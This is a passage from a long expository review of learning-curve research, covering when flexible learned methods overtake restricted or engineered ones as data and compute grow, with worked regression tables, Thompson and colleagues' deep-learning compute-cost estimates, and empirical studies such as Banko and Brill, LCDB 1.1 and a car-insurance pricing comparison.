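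Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, were less convinced, noting that logistic regression had not finished ahead on six of the 15 datasets. When they repeated the experiments, they found the predicted pattern on all eight continuous datasets but on only three of the seven discrete ones. The continuous result may slightly overstate the support for the prediction, because where selecting a subset of the variables first made a difference, they reported the runs with selection, which agreed better with the prediction. When they compared logistic regression with a classifier that allowed features to be correlated, the pattern appeared on six of the eight continuous datasets.

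Their simulations are more informative because they knew how the data arose. When the data satisfied the rival method's assumptions, that method was the best or among the best at every sample size they tried. When the data violated the assumptions badly, logistic regression generally did better, and the rival method showed no convincing early lead. This fits the regression example fairly well. True assumptions create no floor, and very wrong ones create a floor so high that the restricted method never leads by much. A visible crossing therefore requires moderately wrong assumptions. However, the simulations had only two features, so naive Bayes had little chance to benefit from the difference between log d and d.

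Brain and Webb (2002), in *The Need for Low Bias Algorithms in Classification Learning*, used similar reasoning to argue that designers should worry more about bias when datasets are large. They divided error into bias, which comes from the typical model an algorithm produces, and variance, which comes from differences between the models it produces from different samples. They expected more data to reduce variance in particular. To test this, they trained naive Bayes and four versions of a decision-tree program on seven datasets, starting with 32 examples and repeatedly doubling the training set. In 28 of 35 comparisons, bias made up a larger share of the error at the largest size than at the smallest.

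That supports the reasoning, but Brain and Webb measured the composition of each algorithm's error and did not test whether low-bias algorithms overtook the others. Two of their results also depart from the simple account. The trees' bias generally fell as data increased, because a decision tree can grow with its sample and so is not confined to a fixed family. The bias of naive Bayes, which should have stayed roughly level, rose on six of the seven datasets.

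A restricted method can get worse with more data. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) describes cases in which error reaches a minimum at some finite sample size and then rises permanently. This happens when the model's assumptions are wrong and the training procedure optimises something other than the score used to judge the model. Naive Bayes often meets both conditions, though Brain and Webb did not establish that this was the cause. If the engineered method's error curve turns upwards, the crossing comes earlier than it would if the error stayed at a constant floor.

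### Bounds and actual curves

Many of these results are guarantees for the hardest problem, and two such bounds can cross without any pair of actual learning curves crossing. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) points out that classical theory lets the hardest problem change with the sample size, so one problem may be the worst at 100 examples and another at 10,000. The bound therefore follows the upper edge of many learning curves rather than a single curve that anyone would measure, and each of those curves may fall much faster than the bound. This objection doesn't apply to the regression example, because Belkin and colleagues' formula gives the expected error itself.

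The learning curve of the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the most similar training example, depends heavily on the problem. Viering and Loog give its exact error in two cases. If two equally common classes are far apart, the error after n training examples is 2^(−n), so it halves with every new example. In one problem with overlapping classes, the error instead approaches one third, and the excess over one third shrinks roughly as 1.5/n². The best possible rule for that problem is wrong only a quarter of the time, so even a very flexible method can level off above the lowest possible error.

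Bousquet and colleagues asked how well the best learner can do on each fixed problem, assuming its family contains rules with almost no error. They proved that only three kinds of curve are possible.

- Error falls exponentially if, for example, the family is a finite list of rules. Each bad rule on the list has a fixed chance of being caught out by the next example, so the chance that one survives shrinks geometrically.
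- Error falls as 1/n for some infinite families, such as all cut-off points on a line.
- Error falls arbitrarily slowly for the broadest families, such as all rules whatsoever. It still goes to zero on every problem, but however slow a timetable one sets, some problem will make the learner miss it again and again.

*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) extends the theory to noisy problems and to families that contain no near-perfect rule. It shows that a learner's excess error over the best rule in the family shrinks at one of four rates: exponential for finite families, and nearly exponential, slightly faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slow for infinite ones.

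An engineer who chooses among a short list of designs can thus approach the lowest error those designs allow exponentially fast, so the restricted method is again the faster one. An unrestricted learner will eventually pass any method that is stuck above the best possible error, but no general guarantee limits how long this takes. Nielsen's complaint about the word "ultimately" in Sutton's essay applies to this theorem too.

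### Regularisation and double descent

Counting parameters, as in the regression example, is a poor way to measure the flexibility of modern networks. Schmidt-Hieber mentions AlexNet, an image-recognition network with 60 million parameters and only 1.2 million training images. By parameter count alone, it would seem to have had far too little data.

Part of the answer is regularisation, steering the fit towards simpler models, for instance by penalising large weights or forcing most of them to zero. Schmidt-Hieber's analysis measures model size by the number of non-zero parameters instead of the total number. Ng and Jordan said that regularisation in effect changes the model family, and they left it out of their comparison.

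Regularisation can remove a crossing. Suppose the full regression in the example penalises the weights of the 990 variables the engineer would have dropped, but not those of the chosen ten. The penalty keeps the engineer's knowledge in the model as a preference that enough data can override. The model behaves like the restricted regression when the penalty is very large and becomes the original full regression when it is zero. If the analyst sets the penalty well at each sample size, the model need never do worse than either regression.

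Double descent is a further problem for parameter counting. In the textbook account, adding variables to a model first lowers its error on new cases and then raises it. In the analysis by Belkin and colleagues, the error rises sharply as the number of variables approaches the number of examples, then falls again as more are added. At the peak, only one set of weights fits the sample perfectly, noise included, and those weights can be very large. With more variables, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the standard procedure picks the smallest. Past the peak, a larger family can therefore have a lower estimation error. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) lists linear regression, kernel methods and neural networks among the models that show this pattern.

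The same peak appears on a learning curve when the model stays fixed and the sample grows. The first two columns below give errors from Belkin and colleagues' formula, applied to the regression example. The last column gives the error under the best uniform penalty on squared weights, using the standard large-sample approximation (√(1 + 4g²) − 1)/(2g), where g = 1,000/n.

| Examples | Restricted | Full | Full with penalty |
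|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.12 | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | infinite | 0.62 |
| 2,000 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 20,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Between 100 and 1,000 examples, more data makes the unpenalised full regression worse. It comfortably outperforms the engineered method at 20,000 examples, but extrapolating its curve from the earlier range would not predict this. The penalty removes the peak in error but brings the crossing forward only from about 10,900 examples to about 9,800, because it shrinks all the weights alike and uses none of the engineer's knowledge.

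*Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) suggests that the textbook account still holds if one measures flexibility by an effective number of parameters, which accounts for the preference for small weights. The error on either side of the peak then forms two similar U-shaped curves over about the same range of that number.

Human knowledge can also remain useful despite double descent. Belkin and colleagues compared two ways of adding variables to a model. If the order is random and the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, using every variable works best, even when there are more variables than examples. If somebody knows which variables matter most and adds those first, the lowest error comes from a model with no more variables than examples.

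## The study of deep learning's computing costs by Thompson and colleagues

Neil Thompson, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three co-authors published *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* in 2020 and revised it heavily in 2022. It links crossing performance curves to the amount of computing required more directly than any other study. It combines a simulation in which the curves cross with data on how much computing real deep-learning models have used, but only the simulation includes an engineered method.

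Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021) illustrate the argument in *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, with a computer that has to tell from an X-ray whether a patient has cancer. In their example, 100 measurable details would settle the question, but nobody knows in advance which 100, and there may be a great many candidates. In the expert approach, specialists choose the details and the system examines only those. It learns quickly and with little computing, but it stops improving if the specialists left out something that matters. In the flexible approach, the system tests as many details as possible and learns which ones matter. This takes far more data and computing, but with enough of both it can outperform the expert system.

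This covers the learned method's low start and the engineered method's plateau, but the article does not say that the learned method has a steeper slope. In its historical example, machine translation, rule-based programs at first did better than statistical ones for Urdu, Arabic and Malay, and deep learning later overtook both kinds almost everywhere. The article gives no scores or dates for these reversals.

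### A simulation with ten relevant variables

The simulation turns the X-ray problem into a regression. The outcome is a weighted sum of variables plus noise, and only 10 of the 1,000 candidate variables have any effect. Four models try to recover the weights from examples:

- The oracle model uses exactly the ten right variables.
- The expert model uses nine of the right variables and one irrelevant one.
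- The flexible model uses all 1,000 and fits them by ordinary least squares.
- The regularised model also uses all 1,000, but fits them with the lasso, a form of regression that penalises large weights in a way that sets most of them to zero.

All four models learn their weights from data, so the only engineered part of the expert model is its list of variables. Thompson and colleagues averaged 1,000 simulations for each case and compared how many examples the models needed to match an oracle trained on 15 examples. The last column below adds a rough count of the arithmetic, calculated by multiplying the number of examples by the number of variables.

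| Model | Examples needed | Arithmetic relative to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 15 | 1 |
| Regularised | 175 | about 1,200 |
| Flexible | 1,500 | 10,000 |

The flexible model's figure follows almost directly from its size. It has a hundred times as many weights as the oracle, and both models have 1.5 examples per weight when their errors match.

The expert model learns its nine correct weights quickly, then levels off because it lacks the tenth. With more data, the regularised model overtakes it. The more the missing variable matters, the sooner this happens. If the ten weights are equal, and signal and noise are as strong as in the previous section's regression example, the expert model's error floor is 0.1. The flexible model then overtakes it at about 10,900 examples, as before. The lasso's squared error falls roughly as s·log(d)/n, where s of the d variables matter. This suggests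 that the regularised model would overtake the expert model after several hundred examples, or a few thousand if the formula's omitted constant is large.

The uniform penalty in the earlier example brought the crossing forward by only about a tenth. The lasso brings it forward much more because it assumes that most variables are irrelevant, and in this simulation they are. So the lasso, which stands in for deep learning, has a correct inductive bias of its own. Thompson and colleagues justify the analogy by pointing out that the usual way of training deep networks also regularises them, but a network's bias may not suit its task this well.

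Regularisation comes much closer to solving the data problem than the computing problem. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to d, the number of candidate variables, with ordinary regression but only as log d with the lasso, just as it does with logistic regression and naive Bayes respectively. But the computer still has to process all d variables for every example. If the candidates increase from a thousand to a million, the lasso needs about 2,000 times as much arithmetic, and ordinary regression a million times as much. In the simulation, the lasso cuts both the data and the computation needed by a factor of about nine. It still needs 12 times the oracle's data but more than a thousand times its computation.

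### The fourth-power argument

Thompson and colleagues also argue, from four assumptions, that the compute needed to train a deep network rises with at least the fourth power of its performance.

1. Performance is one divided by the root mean squared error, so halving the error doubles the performance.
2. This error falls no faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Improving performance by a factor of k therefore takes at least k² times as many examples.
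3. The number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples. The authors' reason is that deep networks work well when they are overparameterised, meaning that they have more parameters than examples.
4. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of examples.

A k-fold improvement takes k² times the examples and k² times the parameters, so it takes k⁴ times the compute. Performing ten times better therefore takes 10,000 times the compute. Thompson and colleagues' exponent is the reciprocal of the slope b, so an exponent of four means that error falls as C^(−0.25), and a larger exponent means a flatter curve.

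Thompson and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and the second assumption is the least secure. It describes what statistical theory can guarantee in general. Bousquet and colleagues proved that error falls exponentially on some individual problems, so the fourth power is not a lower bound there. On hard problems, the fourth power is far too optimistic. At the minimax rate for ten inputs and a smoothness of 2, root mean squared error falls only as n^(−1/7), and the same steps show that the computation required rises as the fourteenth power of performance.

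The third assumption makes deep learning computationally demanding in this argument, because the network grows in proportion to the data. This holds whether or not the network has more parameters than examples. If the model stays the same size, a k-fold improvement takes only k² times as much computation, as with a regression on a fixed list of variables until it nears its floor. On a compute axis, the argument therefore implies a slope of 0.5 for the restricted method and 0.25 for the deep network, so the restricted method has the steeper curve, as it did with the minimax rates.

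### Regressions on published models

Thompson and colleagues reviewed 1,058 research papers to see how computing use had grown in practice. The papers covered image classification, object detection, question answering, machine translation and named-entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in text). Most gave too little information about computing, so the regressions use far fewer models. The main regression, for the ImageNet photograph benchmark, uses 51 models.

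The 2020 version measures compute in two ways. One is the number of operations in a single pass through the network. The other, "hardware burden", multiplies the number of processors by their speed and the training time.

For ImageNet, Thompson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the error rate against the logarithm of operations per pass. The slope was −0.11, so compute rises as about the ninth power of performance. The 95% confidence interval for that exponent is 7 to 13.9. Halving the error therefore takes about 500 times as much compute at the central estimate, with a range of 128 to about 15,000 times across the interval.

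Compute explained 43% of the variance in the logarithm of the error. A typical model's error was about a quarter above or below the fitted line, a difference equivalent to roughly an eightfold change in compute. Despite this scatter, comparing two well-known models gives a similar exponent. Thompson and colleagues report that NASNet-A had half the error of AlexNet and used more than 1,000 times as much computing, which implies an exponent of about ten.

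The 2020 analysis measured operations per pass, which are closer to the compute needed to run a model than to train it, yet the Spectrum article applies the ninth power to training compute. For the 2022 revision of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson and colleagues expanded the collection to 1,527 papers and counted all the operations in training, including any pre-training on other data. The ImageNet exponent rose to about 12, and compute now explained 71% of the variance. The change of measure probably made little difference, because the revised data give almost the same exponent, 12.2, with operations per pass. The larger and more recent set of models is the more likely reason for the increase.

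| Task and measure | Cost exponent, 2020 | Models | Cost exponent, 2022 (95% interval) | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, operations | 9 | 51 | 12.1 (10.6–14.1) | 80 |
| ImageNet, hardware burden | about 14 | 13 | 10.8 (9.5–12.3) | 104 |
| Question answering, hardware burden | 7.7 | 16 | 10.5 (8.3–14.3) | 12 |
| Object detection, hardware burden | about 50 | 33 | 16.0 (13.0–21.3) | 20 |
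| Named-entity recognition, hardware burden | about 50 | 13 | 37.2 (20.4–200) | 12 |
| English–French translation, hardware burden | about 50 | 13 | no estimate | – |

The estimates outside ImageNet are unstable. The exponent for object detection fell from about 50 to 16 in two years, and Thompson and colleagues dropped translation because the models differed too little in computing power. The exponents come from dividing by a slope, so when the slope is very small, a small error in it changes the exponent a lot. A slope published as 0.02, for instance, could have been anything from 0.015 to 0.025 before rounding, which gives exponents from 67 down to 40. The two ImageNet estimates for 2022 agree better, but they are not independent, because only 36 of the models came with hardware figures and Thompson and colleagues estimated hardware burden for most of the others from those models' operation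 counts.

The ImageNet result holds under some changes of method. When Thompson and colleagues estimated the line for the most efficient tenth of models instead of the average, the exponent was 11 in 2020 and 11.9 in 2022. A formula in which compute rises exponentially with performance fits slightly worse than the power law in both versions. The two formulas diverge enormously outside the range of the data, which matters for the paper's projections of what future accuracy targets would cost. Neither formula includes a floor on error, so the regressions cannot show whether deep learning has a plateau of its own.

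### Three years of algorithms for tenfold compute

Because algorithms also improved during the years the data cover, Thompson and colleagues added the year of publication to the ImageNet regression. In both the 2020 and the revised data, three years of progress lowered the error as much as a tenfold increase in compute, equivalent to slightly more than doubling compute each year. In the 2020 data, adding the year raised the explained variance from 43% to 55% and left the compute slope unchanged. In the revised data, it raised the cost exponent from 12.1 to 15.5, so some of the improvement attributed to compute in the simpler regression had come from better methods that arrived at the same time.

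This is evidence against the idea that the curves hold still. If the time trend is right, the ImageNet line combines movement along a curve with repeated shifts of the curve. A laboratory that had kept its 2012 algorithm and simply bought more processors would have improved more slowly than the line suggests. The authors were careful about what the trend means. In the first version they noted that it might apply less to the best models than to the rest, and that finding a better algorithm may itself take more computing. (Thompson is also a co-author of the later study by Gundlach and colleagues, which examines algorithmic gains through controlled experiments.)

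### No engineered curve in the data

All the models in the regressions are deep networks, so the data show how much compute learned methods have needed but offer no comparison with engineered ones. They cannot show that learned methods started behind, that engineered methods levelled off, or that the learned slope was steeper. On ImageNet, the learned slope is very shallow, at around 0.1.

The closest thing to an engineered curve is in the supplement, which recounts the early ImageNet competitions. In 2010 the winning team used hand-designed image features and a support vector machine, and the right label was missing from its five best guesses for 28.2% of the pictures. AlexNet cut this error rate to 16.4% in 2012. Researchers kept improving one family of hand-designed features until 2014. But the supplement gives no compute figures for these systems, and the regressions use a stricter error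 measure that counts only the first guess. The results show that a learned method overtook the engineered ones, but not whether the older approach had reached a plateau or simply had a worse algorithm at the time. Engineered methods also can't be assumed to be flat in general, since Thompson and colleagues mention weather prediction and computer chess as fields where progress has also relied on growing computing power.

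The revised paper cites one comparison on real data. Cunha and colleagues (2021) tested neural and non-neural text classifiers and found that the non-neural ones did better with limited data and the neural ones with plentiful data. The non-neural methods ran more than 23 times faster, with a 5% loss in performance. This supports the idea that the performance curves cross as the amount of data grows, though most non-neural text classifiers are learned methods too.

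### Published models and controlled experiments

Published models differ in design, training recipe and scale all at once, and some of their designers wanted a small or fast network more than an accurate one. A regression across published papers therefore does not give a scaling law for any one method, as a controlled experiment that changes only the scale can. The first version of the paper did not resolve this problem and cited none of the main controlled scaling studies of the time. The revision has a section on them.

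Thompson and colleagues reply that they are studying the progress of a field. A controlled experiment covers only the models its authors chose to build, such as language models trained with one optimiser, and misses whatever other researchers invent. A survey of published models includes those inventions. Yet Thompson and colleagues found that two families of image classifier, ResNet and NASNet, improved faster with compute than the field as a whole, although one would expect the field's inventions to give it the faster rate. NASNet's compute exponent was only 5.3, against 12.2 for the field.

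They suspect that such steep curves come from scaling models down. An excellent model that became useless with one less training operation would appear to scale extremely well, but only because the smaller version is so bad. They also extrapolated the NASNet curve to the compute of one of the largest vision models and got an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points lower than that of the best existing model. Since nobody had built such a NASNet, they doubt that the curve continues that far. EfficientNet, a family of models that stayed close to the best known accuracy at most scales, had an exponent of 12.3, almost the same as the field's.

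The warning about weak small models is sound, and it applies to any crossing calculated from a steep fitted slope. The NASNet argument is less convincing. NASNet's absence from the top of the rankings could mean that its curve flattens, or that nobody paid to train a large enough version. Measurement error could also explain the field's shallow slope. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that papers report training times loosely, rarely state the numerical precision used and sometimes confuse two ways of counting operations. Random errors of this kind in the compute figures flatten a fitted line, which would make the cost exponent look too high.

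Even if the reply succeeds, it addresses a different question. Predicting a crossing requires a particular method's curve and a separate estimate of how fast new algorithms shift it. The survey roughly estimates the shift, but controlled experiments are better suited to measuring the curve.

### The price of staying on the curve

Thompson and colleagues accepted much the same picture as Sutton but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Sutton relied on computing becoming exponentially cheaper. Thompson and colleagues calculated that better hardware accounted for only a factor of six in the thousandfold increase in computing between AlexNet and NASNet-A. The rest came from using more processors or running them for longer, which costs more. They described a European supermarket chain that abandoned a markedly more accurate deep-learning system for predicting purchases because managers thought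 it too expensive to train and run. Without a breakthrough in efficiency, Thompson and colleagues expected researchers to turn back towards experts who can identify what a system needs to learn.

Some researchers thought this premature. In a discussion published by AIhub (2021), Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University and Stephen Hanson of Rutgers University both called the Spectrum article misleading. Dietterich complained that it dismissed Google's specialised chips as unused, but the article lists them among the hardware already in service. He argued more convincingly that deep learning was in a temporary period of brute force, and that a theory of why it works would show how to remove the waste. Neither he nor Hanson disputed the regression, but they expected the curve to shift, and the study's own time trend suggests it was already shifting. Gill (2024) reports in *CCC @ AAAS* that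 co-author Gabriel Manso was still presenting the ImageNet curve in 2024, but also said that gains in algorithmic efficiency can matter as much as better hardware.

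## Experiments in which the best algorithm changes as data grows

An experimenter can test directly whether the ranking of methods changes with the amount of data by training several of them on growing samples of the same data and scoring them all on the same held-out cases. According to Viering and Loog, researchers have studied crossing learning curves since the 1970s, sometimes under the name "scissor effect". Crossings are common in these experiments but don't always occur.

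Nearly all of the experiments compare learned methods, usually a simple learner that makes strong assumptions and a flexible one that makes few. They are therefore a good test of the mechanism from learning theory, in which the simple learner does well with little data and then reaches the lowest error it can. They provide much weaker evidence about the replacement of hand-built systems. They also vary the number of examples rather than the amount of compute, and the flexible method often uses far more compute at every sample size.

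### From a million words to a billion

Around 2000, researchers in language processing usually compared their methods on about a million words or less, although hundreds of billions of words were already available online. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) tried several methods on far more text. Their companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, describes one such experiment.

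The task was to fill in a missing word in a sentence by choosing between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "affect" and "effect". It suits a very large experiment because any well-edited text contains the right answers, so nobody has to label the examples. Banko and Brill collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts, literature and other prose, about a thousand times more than anyone had used for the task before. They tested the programs on a million words from the Wall Street Journal, excluded from the training text, and averaged the accuracy over ten sets of confusable words.

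They compared five learners, all with default settings: a memory-based learner, a decision tree, two methods that adjust the weights of clues after mistakes (winnow and the perceptron), and transformation-based learning, which builds up a list of correction rules. The memory-based learner, which was extremely simple, looked up the words immediately before and after the gap and chose whichever candidate had appeared most often between them in the training text. If it had never seen that pair, it tried the preceding word alone, then the following word alone, and finally chose the most common candidate overall.

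This simple memory-based learner was among the best of the five with a million words but the worst with a billion. The learner that had been worst at a million words improved a great deal with more data. Banko and Brill did not say which learner that was, because they did not want the paper to become a contest between algorithms, so the experiment shows that the ranking changed but not which kind of method benefited most. The memory-based learner probably fell behind because it used only the two neighbouring words, but this is a guess, since Banko and Brill also wrote that all five learners used the same features.

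The amount of data mattered more than the choice of learner. The worst learner with about 20 million words did better than the best learner with one million. Banko and Brill concluded that there was no reason to expect comparisons made on a million words to hold at larger scales. They advised the field to put considerably more effort into enlarging training collections and making methods run on them, and less into trying new learners on small ones. They could not run one of their five learners on more than 100 million words.

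Their results also show that an apparent plateau can be misleading. Before the main experiment, they trained winnow on up to a million words and plotted its accuracy on a linear horizontal axis, where the curve seemed to level off. Yet in the main experiment, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of words, all the way to a billion. A method that improves this way gains as much between one million and ten million words as between 100,000 and one million, but on a linear axis it looks as if it has nearly stopped improving. An apparent plateau on such a plot may therefore mean only that each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the amount of data.

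To see what would limit further progress, Banko and Brill examined a sample of the errors winnow still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the sentence contained an informative word that had never appeared in the training text, so more data could in principle fix these. In 42%, the nearby words that the learner considered did not contain enough information to settle the choice. More data would not fix these errors, because they came from people's decision about which clues to give the learner. The remaining 1% were errors in the newspaper.

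Most language tasks do not come with free labels, so Banko and Brill estimated what it would cost to create them. Their example was labelling every word in a billion-word collection with its part of speech, starting from the output of a program that was already 95% accurate. If a person earning $10 an hour checked every label at an average of 5.5 seconds each, the work would cost about $15 million. If software could find exactly the wrong labels, the cost would fall to about $2 million, and if one correction could also fix ten similar mistakes, it would fall to $200,000. Both savings depend on tools that did not exist. A plot of accuracy against number of words does not show the cost of this human work, which Brooks complained about.

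### Logistic regression against decision trees

Banko and Brill used a single task, while Perlich, Provost and Simonoff (2003), in *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression*, looked for crossings between the two methods on 36 yes-or-no classification datasets. The largest training sets ranged from 320 medical records to 1.2 million patents. Logistic regression, the simpler method, adds up weighted variables. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the variables and can grow more branches as it gets more data, so it can represent combinations of variables that a weighted sum misses.

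For each dataset, Perlich and colleagues set aside between a quarter and a third of the cases for testing and trained both methods on growing samples of the rest. They repeated this ten times and averaged the curves. The smallest samples had about five times as many examples as logistic regression had parameters, so the experiments did not test logistic regression with barely more examples than parameters.

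Logistic regression generally did better on small samples and decision trees on large ones. Viering and Loog count 15 datasets out of 36 on which the curves crossed. On the other 21, one method stayed ahead over the whole range of sample sizes, though the curves may cross outside it.

This helped to explain the results of an earlier comparison of the two methods on 32 datasets by Lim, Loh and Shih (2000). Perlich and Provost (2002), in *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression for Learning Rankings*, report that logistic regression had a 7% lower average error rate in that comparison than C4.5, the standard decision-tree program. Perlich and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the small size of the datasets. On larger datasets, methods based on C4.5 were often more accurate. A benchmark of small datasets can therefore favour the simple method for years without anyone noticing that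 the result depends on dataset size.

Perlich and colleagues found that whether trees or logistic regression performed better depended on both sample size and separability, meaning how clearly the variables distinguish the two classes despite the noise in the data. Trees tended to win when the classes were easy to separate and the sample was large, while logistic regression was preferable when the classes overlapped heavily.

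This is probably because a tree divides its examples into small groups and predicts the majority class in each. If 95% of the cases in a group belong to one class, a single example identifies the majority class 95% of the time. If only 60% do, it takes about 65 examples to be equally sure. Choosing correctly also helps less, since it lowers the group's error from 60% to 40% rather than from 95% to 5%. Noise does less harm to logistic regression, which uses all the examples to estimate one set of weights, so the crossing comes later when the data are noisier.

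Perlich and colleagues judged the methods on accuracy and on how well they ranked cases by probability, as a bank might rank loan applicants by risk. At a given sample size, the trees compared less favourably on ranking than on accuracy. With the same data, a flexible method may therefore have overtaken a simple one on one score while still being behind on another.

Strang and colleagues compared linear with non-linear methods on a much larger collection of 294 datasets. They found evidence, according to Viering and Loog, that non-linear methods do better on large datasets and that the number of variables also matters. This evidence is broader but less direct, because large datasets may differ from small ones in other ways, such as noise or how people collected them. Taking growing samples from one dataset, as Perlich and colleagues did, removes those differences.

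### Claims that the curves do not cross

In 1996, Ron Kohavi plotted learning curves for naive Bayes and C4.5 on nine datasets. On eight of them, one method was ahead at every sample size. Perlich and colleagues quote his conclusion that in most cases "even with much more data, the learning curves will not cross".

They replied that his datasets may have been too small to reach the crossing, which is plausible. In the earlier regression example, an experimenter who had to stop at 5,000 examples would have seen the restricted model ahead throughout. Synthetic data also support the reply. Perlich and colleagues cite an experiment by Domingos and Pazzani (1997) in which naive Bayes did better than a rule learner on small samples, even though the rule learner could represent the true relationship exactly. The rule learner did worse there only because its estimates varied more from sample to sample,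 and it did better on large samples.

But this reply can explain away any failure to find a crossing, since a larger dataset is always imaginable. Perlich and colleagues had far more data than most of their predecessors and still found no crossing on 21 of their 36 datasets. Ng and Jordan's comparison had a similar rate of crossings, and theory does not predict one when the simple method's assumptions are true. In some of Kohavi's examples, the tree was ahead from the smallest sample onwards, which contradicts the idea that the flexible method always starts behind, unless the curves crossed at an even smaller size.

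Viering and Loog mention a claim that learning curves do not cross in deep learning, and suggest that deep networks may be an exception for reasons nobody yet understands. The insurance study described below includes several neural networks whose curves do cross, so the exception cannot cover all neural networks.

### Curve shapes on 265 datasets

These arguments all assume that learning curves are fairly smooth and that more data reduces error. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested this on a large scale in *LCDB 1.1*. Their Learning Curves Database covers 28 learners, including variants, and 265 datasets. The training sets start at 16 examples and grow by about 9% at each step, and each curve averages 25 runs. Building the database took about 600,000 hours of processor time.

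Yan and colleagues call a curve well-behaved if error never rises with more data and each additional example helps less than the one before. About 14% of the curves violated at least one of these conditions by a statistically significant margin. In an earlier version of the database, which had fewer training-set sizes, the figure was about 8%. The tests use a strict standard for violations, so they probably miss some, although up to five percentage points of the total could be false alarms.

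On the 72 most carefully selected datasets, about 7% of curves ended significantly above an earlier low point, and about 4% rose to a peak and then fell. Some learners showed these patterns much more than others.

| Learner | Share of badly behaved curves |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.5% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 1.9% |
| Random forest | 3.0% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Naive Bayes (Gaussian version) | 24.9% |
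| Neural network | 27.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
| Support vector machine (sigmoid version) | 58.1% |

Several of these numbers have known explanations. Linear discriminant analysis, which draws a straight boundary between classes, usually had its peak where the number of examples was about equal to the number of variables, as does the unpenalised regression discussed earlier. Gaussian naive Bayes often got permanently worse with more data, which theory allows when a method's assumptions are wrong. Some of the neural network's peaks occurred because the software trains on small batches of examples, and at certain sample sizes the last batch contained only one or a few, which disrupted training. After Yan and colleagues put all the variables on a common scale, the network's share of badly behaved curves on the 72 selected datasets fell from 29% to 7%.

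A curve that rises at some point is hard to describe with a formula and even harder to extrapolate. When Yan and colleagues fitted power laws to their curves, the typical squared error at points within the range of the data was more than ten times larger for curves that rose at some point than for curves that only fell.

Yan and colleagues measured crossings by comparing each pair of learners at the smallest and largest training sets and recording how often the ranking reversed. They report a separate rate for each pair instead of an overall rate, which would depend mostly on the choice of learners. The rates differ widely, perhaps because similar learners stay in the same order on almost every dataset while very different ones often swap.

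Yan and colleagues then showed how crossings affect successive halving, a common shortcut for choosing among several learners. A researcher trains all the learners on a small sample, drops the worst, trains the rest on more data and repeats. Yan and colleagues tried this on five learners whose curves rarely cross and on five whose curves often do. In the first group, the shortcut almost always picked the best learner or the runner-up. In the second group, it picked neither about 80% of the time when it started with 16 examples. It did much better when it started with 59, which means that many of the important crossings must happen very early.

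Early crossings like these have little to do with the history of AI, because a method that takes the lead at 40 examples will already be ahead in almost any real project, so nobody will remember it overtaking another method. The learners also ran with default settings. Tuning them carefully, including their penalties, would probably remove some of these crossings and move others.

### Pricing car insurance with four million records

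*Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (Richman, 2026) comes closer to a comparison between an established professional method and a neural network. The study used about 4.5 million records from a large motor insurer to predict how often customers make claims. Each record covers one policy for a short period, and only about 5% contain a claim.

Insurers traditionally use a generalised linear model for this. It multiplies a base rate by separate factors for the driver's age, the territory, the type of vehicle, and so on. Unless an actuary adds a special term, being young raises the predicted rate by the same percentage in every kind of car. A plain neural network receives the same information but can learn by itself how factors combine, for instance that young drivers are especially risky in powerful cars.

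Richman trained both kinds of model on samples of six sizes, each containing all the smaller ones, and tested them on a fixed tenth of the records. The score is the Poisson deviance, which measures how badly the predicted claim rates fit the actual claims, so lower is better. The differences look tiny because most of the deviance comes from the unpredictability of accidents. Richman trained five sizes of plain network, and the table shows the smallest and the largest.

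| Training records | Linear model | Smallest network | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 202,000 | 0.29343 | 0.29424 | 0.30179 |
| 404,000 | 0.29284 | 0.29267 | 0.29450 |
| 1.01 million | 0.29236 | 0.29185 | 0.29199 |
| 2.02 million | 0.29212 | 0.29139 | 0.29118 |
| 3.03 million | 0.29204 | 0.29109 | 0.29086 |
| 4.03 million | 0.29200 | 0.29098 | 0.29058 |

The linear model beats every plain network at 202,000 records and loses to the smallest one at 404,000. Interpolating between these two points on a logarithmic scale puts the crossing near 360,000 records. The same calculation for the four larger networks gives crossings between about 530,000 and 860,000. The largest network starts furthest behind, overtakes the linear model last and finishes best, much like the third curve in Chung's drawing. The largest network passes the smallest between one and two million records.

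#### The linear model's floor

The linear model falls behind because its deviance approaches a floor. From 1.01 million records onwards, the deviance fits a floor of about 0.2919 plus a term that halves whenever the data doubles, as expected for a regression with a fixed list of variables. Viering and Loog cite a classical result for probability models with d parameters, which implies that the deviance above the floor should be about d/n after n examples. With about 600 parameters, the linear model should be 0.00015 above its floor at 4.03 million records, and the estimate from its scores is 0.00012. The best plain network already had a deviance of 0.29166 at 1.01 million records, which is below the linear model's floor. If the pattern continues, this linear model won't catch up however much data is added.

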